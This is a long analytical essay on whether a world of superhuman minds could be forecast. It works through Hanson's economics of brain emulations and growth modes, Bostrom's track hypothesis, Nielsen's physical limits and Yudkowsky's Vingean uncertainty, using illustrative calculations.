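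Vinge commented on this article in "Signs of the Singularity", his own essay for the same issue. As quoted on Hanson's blog, Vinge said that by focusing on economics Hanson "produces spectacular insights while avoiding much of the distracting weirdness". He added that weirdness "necessarily leaks into the latter part of his discussion", where billions of tiny robots share a skyscraper and trillions of copies of a few docile people do the work.

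The praise matters because it comes from Vinge. He did not dismiss the economics as an attempt to describe the indescribable, and he was not pointing out a mistake when he remarked on weirdness. He had known about the project since at least 1994, when Hanson thanked him for comments on a draft. Hanson could also be largely right about emulations without contradicting Vinge's view of stronger minds, because in the 1998 exchange Vinge counted uploading, in its most conservative form, as only weak superhumanity.

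Hanson's published opening was bolder than he had intended. In the magazine, he expects a break with the past "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but in the last draft he sent, he wrote only that one "may" come and that it might be just as dramatic.

### The wage argument, with invented numbers

Hanson argued in 1994 that uploads would be copied until wages fell to about the lowest level that any competent upload would accept. His example is a contract lawyer who becomes an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy already knows contract law, so it can start earning immediately. If the wage is well above what the copy needs, a lender could finance its brain and body and expect to be repaid.

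The following numbers are invented, to show how the argument works. Suppose that 10,000 human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year each, and that the wage falls as lawyers become more numerous:

w = $100,000 × √(10,000 / n),

where w is the yearly wage and n is the number of lawyers of both kinds. Suppose also that an emulated lawyer costs $10,000 a year, which covers hardware, power, cooling, space and repayments on the loan for making the copy.

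| Lawyers at work | Yearly wage | Wage minus the cost of an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| 40,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| 160,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

At first, each new copy earns $90,000 a year more than it costs, so lenders will fund more. At 40,000 lawyers the surplus has shrunk to $40,000, but another copy is still profitable. Copying stops at a million lawyers, when one more would earn only what it costs to run. A human lawyer who needs $30,000 a year to live has to find other work once there are more than about 111,000 lawyers.

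Lawyers' total pay has risen from $1 billion to $10 billion, although each lawyer now earns a tenth as much. Wages could fall in this way while total wealth rises, as Hanson expects. But total pay rises in this example only because of the demand curve I chose. If clients had little use for extra contracts, lawyers' total pay would fall too, and the gains would go to clients, who could now buy legal advice cheaply.

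The result depends on several assumptions, including that copying is quick. If each new lawyer took twenty years to raise and train, growing demand could keep the wage above $10,000 for a very long time. Hanson thinks something like this explains why ordinary wages have risen over the past few centuries, while economies grew faster than populations.

Hanson also assumes that at least one competent lawyer will accept the low wage, and he stresses that very few need to. If 9,999 lawyers refuse to be copied for less than $100,000 and one is content with $10,000, copies of that one lawyer can fill the market. If nobody accepts less than $25,000, copying stops at 160,000. Hanson expected this process to select for willingness to work hard for little pay. Each emulation would have an ordinary human mind, but the mix of minds would soon stop resembling the human population. His argument also requires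 the copies to keep working well on such pay, a psychological assumption that critics dispute.

Hanson noted that some families of copies might centralise decisions about copying to control prices. With these invented numbers, a family that controlled every lawyer would maximise its profit by stopping at 250,000 copies and charging $20,000 for each. It could do so only while it kept rival families out of the trade.

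Governments could restrict copying. If they licensed only 40,000 lawyers, the wage would stay at $50,000, and a licence for an emulation would be worth up to $40,000 a year to its holder. An unlicensed copy could earn the same surplus. Hanson argued in 2008 that without strict worldwide enforcement, surpluses like this would create "a sprawling, unruly black market", so modest enforcement would achieve only modest restrictions. Large numbers of emulations would need a lot of power and cooling, though, which are hard to hide. The derivation shows how strong the temptation to copy illegally would be, but whether governments could resist it is a political question.

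Hanson preferred taxes to bans. A tax of $15,000 a year on each emulation would bring its total cost to $25,000, so copying would stop at 160,000 lawyers. If all 160,000 were emulations, the tax would raise $2.4 billion a year, which the government could give to people who had lost their wages.

This is a standard economic argument about what happens when anyone can enter a market. It gives a strange result only because investors can now produce skilled workers as fast as factories produce machines. The forecaster needs to know what a lawyer costs, what clients will pay and what pay some competent lawyer will accept, but does not have to follow any lawyer's reasoning.

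### The argument from past growth

Hanson also argued from economic history that growth could become far faster. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) uses 54 estimates of world economic output over two million years, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest population figures with newer ones. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, he was the first to study output, and not just population, over so long a span.

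He modelled this history as a few long periods, each with its own steady growth rate. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The world economy was actually doubling only about every 15 years. Hanson explained the gap by arguing that the change from farming to industry was slow and still under way, and that the new kind of growth would not account for more than half of output until 2020.

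To allow for both slow and sudden changes, he combined the old and new kinds of growth with the formula

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

where x and y are the outputs each would give by itself. If a is 1, the formula simply adds them. If a is very large, C is close to whichever output is bigger, so the faster one takes over abruptly. Values near zero give a very gradual change. Hanson's estimate was 2.4 for the start of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the start of industry, which often helped farming and drew on the workers it freed.

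He then asked what another change of this kind would bring. Each period's doubling time was about 145 to 240 times shorter than the one before, if the growth of animal brains counts as the period before hunting. Dividing 6.3 years, or about 330 weeks, by those factors gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A simpler model, which added four exponential curves together, gave 0.05 to 4 years. Several of his methods put the next change between 2067 and 2120, but another gave 1976 or 1996, both of which had already passed when he revised the paper.

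Hanson's estimates also varied widely. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an email from June 1998, Hanson (1998) suggested a doubling time between one month and four years. In the 2008 article he wrote that growth might speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, so that an economy doubling every 15 years would soon double in a week to a month. This is a mistake, because dividing 15 years by those factors gives roughly three weeks to three months. A range of a week to a month fits much better with the 6.3-year doubling time from his earlier model.

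The larger problem is that history contains so few of these changes. Only two, to farming and to industry, are changes in how humans produce things. Hanson gets a third by comparing hunting with the growth of animal brains, although he admits that brain size is not directly comparable with economic output. He assumes that the next speed-up will resemble the earlier ones, as if all were random draws from the same distribution. Even if he is right, a fourth draw has a one in four chance of being larger than all three earlier draws, and the same chance of being smaller than all of them. The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks would therefore have only an even chance of containing the answer. Without the brain data, the chance of landing between the two remaining values falls to one in three. Hanson called the result "a remarkably precise estimate", but three similar values can easily make an estimate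 look more precise than it is.

Past growth may also follow no pattern that can be extended. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* found no very strong reason to think that periods of growth follow any particular pattern in their timing or speed, though it considered Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do. It leaned towards the view that growth accelerated continuously, because more people had more ideas and those ideas supported more people. Hanson had tested a simple curve of that type, and its average error was 10 per cent, against 1.7 per cent for his preferred model. But his preferred model had more parameters, and the early data are poor, because De Long calculated ancient output from population estimates that were mostly guesses.

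Hanson checked what his models would have forecast in 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The one he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the full arrival of industry around 2060. This error is a reason for caution about the model's dates. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote, with what seems the right degree of caution, that the history "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

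None of this history involves emulations, so Hanson needs a separate argument that they could cause such growth. In 2008 he gave three reasons. Factories can make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of workers would fall at that faster rate. And as the economy grew, more money and effort would go into improving computers. These reasons could hold even if the historical pattern were an accident. Unlike Vinge's route to extremely rapid change, they also don't require a mind cleverer than a human.

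### How long the description would stay true

In 2008, Hanson counted nine doublings of the economy during the hunting era, seven during the farming era, and ten so far during the industrial era. If an emulation economy doubled every month, twenty doublings would take less than two years. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests that the era he describes might last only one or two calendar years. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a human would experience one or two thousand years in that time.

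Hanson claims much less about what follows the emulation era. In 1994 he expected the era to end when human-level AI became cheap enough, or when people learned to alter emulated brains substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts of minds. He wrote that it "seems particularly hard to project beyond this point". Vinge associated merging and splitting minds with strong superhumanity, so both men begin to doubt forecasts at a similar point. Hanson thinks a long history can be described before then, but it is long mostly for the emulations, and someone living at human speed would gain perhaps two years of foresight.

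### Whether emulations come first

The whole forecast depends on emulations arriving before other machines that can do the same work more cheaply. Hanson acknowledged this in 1994 by framing his article around what would happen if AI turned out to be very hard. After nine years of AI research, he had the impression that it would, but he noted that many AI researchers disagreed. In 2008 he guessed that copying the brain offered the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century.

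Hanson later gave figures for this in a talk about his book *The Age of Em*. He said he had asked researchers with at least twenty years in AI how far their field had come in that time. They typically answered that it had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the full distance would take 200 to 400 years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, in September 2019, he still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several, and that the boom of that time was similar to earlier ones.

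Hanson's calculation assumes that researchers can judge how much of the distance remains, and that progress will continue at the same rate. He defended the second assumption by arguing that innovation is rarely "lumpy" and that most of it consists of many small improvements. He pointed out that even the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. This is a good argument against expecting one sudden breakthrough, but a much weaker one against acceleration, because small improvements can also come faster and faster.

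By late 2026 his estimate looks badly wrong. AI systems not copied from a brain can already do much of the skilled mental work that Hanson expected emulations to do, and nobody has emulated a human brain. In 2008 he wrote that emulation needed fast enough computers, detailed enough scans and good enough models of every relevant type of brain cell part. He expected the models to take longest. He cited as progress a model of about 10,000 neurons from a rat's brain and a Swedish simulation of 8 million neurons.

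Scanning has improved since then. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, containing about 200,000 cells and roughly half a billion connections. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that piece. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of how each cell responds to signals, which an emulation would have to reproduce. Progress in ordinary AI would probably have to stop for a long time for emulations to arrive first.

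If emulations never come to do most of the work, Hanson's forecast won't be false, because it was conditional. But nobody will be able to check it, and he can't cite the book against Vinge as a successful forecast. Emulations might still arrive after other AI systems, but they would then enter a very different economy. In the invented example, if a program could do a contract lawyer's job equally well for $2,000 a year, no employer would pay $10,000 for an emulation.

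Some of his reasoning would still apply, because it never depended on copying a brain. The wage argument works for any skilled worker that investors can copy cheaply, so the price of a program's legal work should also fall towards the cost of running it. Hanson's three reasons for rapid growth also apply to any machines that can do most mental work. But the income would go to different people. The machines' owners would do very well, while people who had only their labour to sell might not. In 1994 Hanson wrote that having loyal human-level AIs could be like owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as oneself, which would leave the owner with hardly any reason to work.

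The parts of the book that depend on human psychology would apply much less well to minds that engineers had built from scratch. Hanson can describe the loyalties within a clan, or what an emulation does after work, because he assumes that emulations are people. He would need other evidence to say such things about those minds.

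## The view that some features can be predicted and others cannot

Several people in the 1998 exchange thought a forecaster could say something useful even about minds that lacked human psychology. They rejected the idea of a horizon beyond which nothing could be predicted, but they didn't describe life beyond it in detail. They thought a person could work out some features of a superhuman world without following its inhabitants' thoughts, but that many others would be impossible to predict.

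Bostrom gave the fullest version of this view. He pointed out that Unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that we cannot know about the world after the Singularity, not just that we know little about it now. He then predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in an expanding sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. In *The Future of Humanity*, he later accepted that forecasts of technology and society are notoriously unreliable, but called it "misguided" to give up on prediction altogether.

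### Competing agents and economic rationality

Bostrom also expected that if the world after the Singularity contained several independent, competing agents, some of their behaviour would be predictable from economic rationality. He did not explain the reasoning, but economists have a standard argument of this kind.

Suppose a mind prefers tin to zinc, copper to tin, and zinc to copper, and will pay a dollar for each swap it likes. A trader can give it tin for its zinc, then copper for the tin, then zinc for the copper. The mind now has the zinc it started with and three dollars less. If it has $3,000, a thousand rounds will take all of it. Where minds compete for resources, those with such preferences will either change them or lose what they own. A forecaster can therefore expect the survivors to have fairly consistent preferences, without knowing what those preferences are.

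Price differences can be predicted in a similar way. If copper costs $9,000 a tonne in one city and $9,500 in another, and shipping costs $100, anyone who moves a tonne gains $400. The gap should shrink to about $100, and cleverer traders should close it sooner. But we can't predict from this how much copper the traders will use or what they will make with it. Hanson predicts wages, clans and crowded cities by adding human psychology and estimates of particular costs to arguments like these, while Bostrom added neither.

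The prediction also holds only if there are several competitors, and Bostrom suspected that there might not be. Vinge gave another reason for doubt in a short 1996 essay attached to his replies. He noted that bacteria of very different types pass genes to one another, so even the losers contribute to later solutions. Similarly, a failed company's knowledge can pass to others. He imagined superhuman minds that merge and divide in this way, so that competition becomes "more a sharing in which the losers continue to participate".

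Economists can analyze some of this, since they have long studied mergers and bankruptcies. But the argument about copper works only if there is an owner who ends up richer or poorer. If the trader and its victim merge halfway through the swaps, it is unclear who has lost anything.

### The track hypothesis

If a single agent dominated, Bostrom would predict the future from that agent's values. He reasoned that people will create or become the first superintelligence, so they should be able to influence its values. Its technology would let it reshape the world to suit those values. He concluded that one could argue that predicting the world after the Singularity only requires working out what the superintelligence's creators will value.

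In a July 1997 email, Bostrom had been more specific about whose values matter. He wrote that one could argue that the higher-order desires of influential people in the society that builds the first superintelligence will determine everything that follows in a growing sphere around the Earth. A higher-order desire is a desire about what to desire, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. People who could change their ordinary desires at will would presumably change them to fit their higher-order ones.

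This led Bostrom to what he called the track hypothesis. He supposed that influential people hold only a few fundamental values. Each value defines an attractor, a state of the world that contains as much as possible of the thing valued. A track is a course of events that, once begun, leads to one of these attractors unless something from outside intervenes.

Bostrom (1997) illustrated this view in *Predictions from Philosophy?* with a story he called "somewhat ludicrous". In every civilisation like ours, one of two religions appears, A or B, with roughly equal probability. Its followers are so zealous and adaptable that they take over their culture, then use drugs and implanted electrodes to keep believers loyal and win converts. Eventually they rebuild the cosmos to suit their faith, perhaps as giant centrifuges that spin trillions of inscriptions in praise of their god. A forecaster who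 knew all this could not predict which religion would take over, or when, but could be confident that one of them would.

Bostrom suggested several values for our own civilisation "out of the hat", without endorsing any. They included the greatest total pleasure, the average of what present humans want to want, deep or religious experience, maximal reproduction, and practical goods such as safety and computing power. He added annihilation as a possible track, whether or not anyone values it.

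If these six tracks were the only ones and all were equally likely, a forecaster would have a one in six chance of naming the right one, but could be much more confident about anything they have in common. *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on Arbital, a site where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about AI, suggests that we may be able to understand an agent's means without knowing its goals. If we found superconducting cables in an alien machine, we could guess that they carried electricity efficiently, even if we had no idea what the electricity was for. Similarly, most of the values Bostrom discusses would give an agent reason to collect energy and matter, which also supports his prediction about spreading through space.

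But there might be far more than six tracks. Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence could get unintended values by accident, though he said this presupposed a serious mistake. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into park benches, except that it is hard to imagine why anybody would build one. In 2026, developers' methods for giving AI systems the goals they intend are still imperfect, so accidents deserve more weight than he gave them. If values can arise by accident, a list of what influential people want doesn't cover all the possible outcomes. Compromise adds more outcomes, because two groups could divide the universe in any proportion.

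Bostrom admitted that even if the hypothesis were true and we knew which value would win, we might not know much about the future, because it might be too hard to compute which physical structure would achieve the goal. His example was a universe containing the most pleasure possible. Nobody knows whether that would take a few enormous minds or countless tiny ones, or how long each should live. He also accepted that we might have no intuitive grasp of what posthuman life would feel like, and that in this sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But he denied that this would prevent useful predictions about what they do.

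### What no mind can do

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, considered a future event predictable to some extent whenever we have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 US presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified giving Clinton a very high probability. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that we could make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. He thought we could at the very least exclude some possibilities.

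Nielsen was also answering people who said that predictions were pointless because superhuman minds would do anything the laws of physics allow. He replied that we don't yet know what those laws allow, and that we can learn more about it now.

One of his examples was the no-cloning theorem, which says that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that what a machine does to states A and B separately fixes what it does to a combination of them. A copier that turns A into AA and B into BB must therefore turn A + B into

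AA + BB.

But two true copies of A + B would be

(A + B)(A + B) = AA + AB + BA + BB,

which is a different state. Nielsen dated the theorem to 1982, although the physicist James Park had published a proof in 1970 that few people noticed. Either way, physicists had known the necessary facts since the 1920s and took decades to see the consequence. The theorem wouldn't stop anyone copying an emulation stored as an ordinary computer file, because the bits in the file are known.

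Nielsen's other physical examples still hold. He argued that signals cannot travel faster than light, because such signals would allow communication with the past. In 2011 an experiment in Italy seemed to show particles called neutrinos travelling faster than light, but the team later found that a loose cable had distorted the timing. The uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely a particle can have both a position and a momentum, has also held in every test.

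His mathematical examples are slightly weaker. He was right that no algorithm can classify all topological spaces, which are, roughly, shapes that may be stretched but not torn. But this rules out only a single method that works in every case, so a superhuman mind could still classify a great many particular shapes.

Nielsen's last example, a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, concerns a network of simple logic gates, each of which takes in ones and zeros and outputs a one or a zero. A computer given the whole network, gate by gate, can easily find its final output. In the succinct version, the computer gets only a short set of rules that describes every gate. Rules that number the gates with 100 binary digits can describe about 10^30 of them. A machine that checked 10^18 gates a second would take about 40,000 years to check them all. A machine a billion times faster would take about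 21 minutes, but with 200 binary digits it would take about 5 × 10^25 years.

Some networks may have shortcuts, but computer scientists have proved that no ordinary algorithm can solve every case efficiently. Nielsen mistakenly wrote that the proof also covered quantum computers. Specialists strongly expected quantum computers to fail too, but in 1998 nobody had proved this even for ordinary computers that make random choices.

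Whether a limit has been proved or is only expected matters for forecasting. Many specialists once thought that no efficient method existed for factoring very large numbers, but in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found one for quantum computers. Nielsen hoped that solving the field's main open questions would reveal further limits. One of these is whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still open in early December 2026.

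Later writers added limits on how far ahead any mind can predict. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* uses chaos theory, and notes that after about ten days a weather simulation does worse than a guess from historical averages. Heninger (2023) worked through an idealised game of pinball, in which a ball bounces between fixed disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so twelve bounces multiply it by 5^12, or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom is then about as large as a disk, so even a superintelligence could not predict the thirteenth bounce, though it might still play extremely well by reacting to each bounce as it happened.

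Vinge accepted part of Nielsen's argument. He recalled once suggesting that any goal humans could state and objectively measure would be attainable after the Singularity. He granted that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that were unattainable.

Nielsen called such constraints arguably "not so interesting", and he wasn't sure we could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve. But a forecaster can combine a physical limit with an assumption about the minds to predict some constraints on their institutions. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth. To minds that run a million times faster than ours, that would feel like more than 18 hours, and a question and its answer would take a day and a half. Such minds could not hold a worldwide meeting at their normal speed, however clever they were. They would have to slow down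 or leave urgent decisions to those nearby.

### Yudkowsky's objection in 1998

Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that none of the principles people use to predict the future would survive the Singularity. He thought that people imagine life afterwards by changing one thing and unconsciously keeping everything else the same. He traced the assumptions they keep to experience, and ultimately to evolution, the large-scale laws of physics and "mortal game theory".

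Evolution would fail as a guide because superintelligent designers could overrule whatever it had produced. On physics, he gave the example of a basketball in flight, which uses an enormous number of particles to compute a path that a simple integral could give. He expected a simulation to replace the ball, freeing its matter for computing. On game theory, he mostly asked questions, such as whether superintelligences would have conflicting goals or limited resources, and whether there would be more than one distinct agent.

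Those questions are a serious problem for Bostrom's economic prediction, which needs all of these conditions. They also matter for evolution. If many minds copy themselves with small differences and resources are scarce, the kinds that copy themselves fastest will become more common, even if engineers designed them all. Only control over the copying or a lack of competitors would prevent this.

The basketball is a weaker example. Turning it into a computer would change the objects around us but not the speed of light, which would still limit the new computer. This objection therefore doesn't undermine Nielsen's limits.

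Yudkowsky also proposed that anyone arguing about life after the Singularity should be able to program the argument into a "blank-slate AI". The argument about signals crossing the Earth passes this test because it uses only a distance and two speeds. A claim that superhumans would enjoy gossip fails because it assumes they are like us. Yudkowsky himself forecast that superintelligences would be better than us at working out the ultimate good and more likely to act on it. Bostrom rejected that idea in the same exchange, and Yudkowsky later gave it up.

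### Knowing the result without the moves

Ten years later, Yudkowsky argued that we can know something definite about a mind better than our own. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and in any given position he would have guessed the same move for both. For him, believing that Kasparov was better meant expecting Kasparov to win the game.

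He compared this to a friend driving him to the airport through a strange city. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. His confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough, and knows the city, but not on knowing where the journey starts.

Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" to describe how, as an agent becomes more intelligent than us, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. The page rejects the idea that we are "epistemically helpless" about minds smarter than ours. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict every move, since they could then have played as well as it did, but they knew that it would try to win.

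Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, an observer gives a probability for each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that in ten positions the observer can narrow the choice to two moves, one sound and one losing, but can't tell which is which. The observer then gives each move a probability of 50 per cent for both players. If Deep Blue always finds the sound move, it gets through all ten positions, while RandomBlue has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing the same.

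The observer has the same beliefs about Deep Blue's next move as about RandomBlue's, so the greater confidence in Deep Blue must come from believing that it chooses moves because they help it win. So if Deep Blue makes an unexpected move, it is probably better than any the observer had considered, while a surprise from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

Chess ratings put a number on this confidence. Under the system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player whose rating is d points higher than an opponent's has an expected score per game of

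E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points, −d/400 is −2, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over 100 games, the weaker player can expect about one point in total, perhaps from two draws.

Predicting the moves is much harder than predicting the result. Someone who guessed each of the stronger player's moves with 90 per cent accuracy would get 40 in a row right only about 1.5 per cent of the time (0.9^40 ≈ 0.015). A player 800 rating points behind would guess far less accurately, yet could be almost certain of losing. In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity (Ep. 22)*, Kasparov said that the best humans no longer play machines because "you know the outcome".

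Being confident that a player will win one game does not justify the same confidence that it will win every game in a long series. In *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, the writer would bet their life savings that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying human games, would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together, won one. If we ignore draws, a rating lead of 800 points gives AlphaZero about a 99 per cent chance of winning each game, but only a 37 per cent chance of winning the bet, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37. To have a 95 per cent chance of winning the bet, it would need a lead of about 1,300 points.

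### Why a society is harder than a chess game

Yudkowsky could predict Kasparov's win because he knew what Kasparov wanted and what counted as success. If a grandmaster wants to let a young nephew win, an 800-point rating lead doesn't help us predict the result.

A society has no single goal of this kind. Its members want different things, and no rule defines which outcomes count as a win for the society as a whole. It also has no end point at which to score the result, and no record of past wins and losses from which to calculate a rating.

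Most contests in a society of superhuman minds would be between superhuman minds. When two players are equally strong, d is zero and the formula gives 0.5, so it doesn't help us predict which will do better. Vingean uncertainty is most informative when one agent is far stronger than all its opponents. It therefore fits Bostrom's single dominant agent much better than a society of many such minds, and even then we would need to know what that agent wants.

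Chess also limits what the players can do, whereas nobody has a complete list of the possible actions in the real world. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over.

Even a known goal and a perfect scoring rule may not be enough to predict the outcome when luck matters. *Playing in the dark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts a strong poker professional's edge over a competent player at about 5 per cent of the money wagered. Below roughly 100,000 hands, luck outweighs this edge. Skill shows clearly in the long run because the expected gain grows in proportion to the number of hands, while the typical swing from luck grows only with its square root. But a society's history happens only once, and a few early accidents could decide which minds control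 the most resources.

Parts of a society do have known goals, though. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that a thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, even if nobody can say when the heating will come on. Similarly, many central banks announce an inflation target, often 2 per cent, and for long periods people could forecast inflation several years ahead much better than they could forecast interest rates. Forecasting from the target failed badly in 2022, when inflation passed 9 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in Britain. A forecaster could make similar predictions about a superhuman institution with a public target, but would need reasons to think that it intended to meet the target and was able to.

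### What insects get right about people

In an email on 7 September 1998, the programmer and cryptographer Hal Finney responded to the common claim that we will understand posthumans no better than insects understand us. He argued that insects probably don't understand anything, so we learn little from their failure to understand people in particular. A fairer comparison would use something that insects can do.

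Finney suggested that an insect's instincts contain a simple model of the world. A butterfly finds flowers, rests when it needs to and avoids large animals. It treats a person as a possible threat, which is correct in a limited way, since some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived successfully alongside humans, often to our detriment. They can't predict elections, but elections don't affect them. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans, and thought Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might be an example.

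Nielsen similarly noted that humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition of "dominant". Superintelligent machines might likewise occupy a niche that people hardly use, and the parts of human life they left alone would remain about as predictable as before. Vinge found this plausible and suggested that such minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. But he warned that "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck in our part of the world.

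Finney's examples, fleas and cockroaches, are biased towards insects that did well. The Rocky Mountain locust formed some of the largest swarms recorded in North America, but it was extinct by the early twentieth century, probably because settlers had ploughed and irrigated the valleys where it bred. The locust had no instinct that could have let it predict this. So a simple creature can predict some of the things about humans that matter to it, but it may miss the most important one.

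Insects also got their models through natural selection, over many generations in which those that reacted badly died. People meeting superhuman minds for the first time would have no such history, so they would have to develop their models in advance by reasoning. Whether they could do this depends on whether human reasoning can follow minds more capable than our own.

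## Whether people could understand minds more capable than their own

### Goldfish and general language

In his 1993 essay, Vinge compared the change he expected to the gap between humans and the lower animals. He often used goldfish as an example, saying that superhuman minds would be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a goldfish's. Hanson replied in 1998 that this treats intelligence as a scale on which no creature can understand anything much higher up. He thought the gap that matters lies between minds that can think abstractly and minds that can't. A goldfish can't think abstractly, so it wouldn't understand a description even of another goldfish.

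Hanson argued that our ancestors crossed this gap when they acquired general language, which lets people make claims about things they have never encountered. After that, he argued, how well one mind can understand the general nature of another depends mostly on how much it knows about minds. He thought even some "really stupid" computer programs could understand nearly anything if it was explained in enough detail.

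The example of the programs uses the word "understand" loosely. A program that stores the fact that Ann is Ben's mother, along with a rule about mothers and children, can work out that Ben is Ann's child. Few people would say it understands motherhood. If this is all that understanding requires, people could probably understand a superhuman mind, but that understanding might be of little use to them.

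Hanson's argument explains why goldfish can't understand us, but it doesn't rule out a second gap somewhere above the human level. Vinge sometimes used chimpanzees instead, and they are a harder case for Hanson. Chimpanzees in language experiments have learned a hundred signs or more but hardly any grammar, and they presumably don't notice what they are missing. We might not notice a similar gap in our own abilities. Hanson allowed that the best account of the most successful new minds might need concepts that nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that such concepts couldn't be explained to us or that we couldn't develop them ourselves.

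### The argument from universal computation

Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commentators, gave a reason to doubt that there is a second gap. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that can do the work of any other computing machine, if it has a description of that machine and enough time and memory. Sullivan thought that people can act as such machines, since a patient person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program step by step. If a superhuman mind is also a kind of computer, a person could in principle work through anything it can do.

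Sullivan compared the difference between such a mind and ours to the difference between a Pentium and an 8086, an older Intel processor. The Pentium is much faster, but both can run the same kinds of program. A difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and he thought only faith could support the belief that a higher mind would differ from ours in this way. He imagined a mind to which infinite numbers were as obvious as the number line is to us. He didn't find this very profound, because people have learned to reason about infinite numbers despite having no instinct for them.

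The weak point is the condition about time and memory. If a superhuman mind performed 10^15 steps a second, the figure Hanson used in 1994 for an ordinary brain, a person working through one step a second would need about 32 million years to follow one second of its thought. Hanson argued that humanity as a whole doesn't share the limits of individuals, since groups already manage systems that no member fully understands. If eight billion people could divide the steps perfectly, they would finish in about 35 hours, but none of them would know what the thought was about.

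Sullivan accepted that there could be ideas "we don't have the memory to hold the parts of". To understand such an idea, a person would need a shorter version of it. Some long calculations can be shortened. For example, adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 takes 999,999 additions, but multiplying 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halving the result gives the same answer.

Other calculations may have no short version. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of them the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate. Anyone can look up the best move, yet strong players find most of the moves in such endings incomprehensible. Turing's result doesn't tell us whether most superhuman ideas would have a short version, like the sum, or would be more like the endgame.

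### What Vinge conceded

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand more capable ones in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He gave reasons for his intuition that the view was wrong, but acknowledged that several depended on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like. In particular, he drew analogies with distributed systems, in which many computers share a task. In his reply to Sullivan, he added that he didn't expect superhumans to discover first causes or compute effectively with infinite numbers.

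His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he defended a milder one, that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson accepted this in an email on 7 September 1998 and also granted that higher technologies might allow styles of thought "radically different from ours".

The two men therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest, and the strong claim has no argument behind it that Vinge himself thought decisive. The milder claim is easier to accept partly because it is vague. It would be true whether superhuman progress were slightly harder to follow than the development of the microchip or almost impossible to follow.

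Vinge had been moving towards Hanson's view for five or ten years. He now thought that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect. Awareness is probably a small part of what the human mind does, too. He imagined a creature much like a human but with extraordinarily good "intuition", whose lower levels sorted vast amounts of information and passed the results up to a part that made decisions.

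Sullivan compared superhuman minds to companies. He had heard that nobody could fully understand a Boeing 747, and he pointed out that a human chief executive makes decisions based on far more work than any one person could do. On this view, we could talk to the top level of a superhuman mind much as shareholders question an executive.

But the top level might be unable to explain its own best ideas. People recognise a friend's face instantly but can't say how, and a superhuman might grasp a theory of matter in the same way. Somebody who studied the lower levels from outside would then have to supply the explanation.

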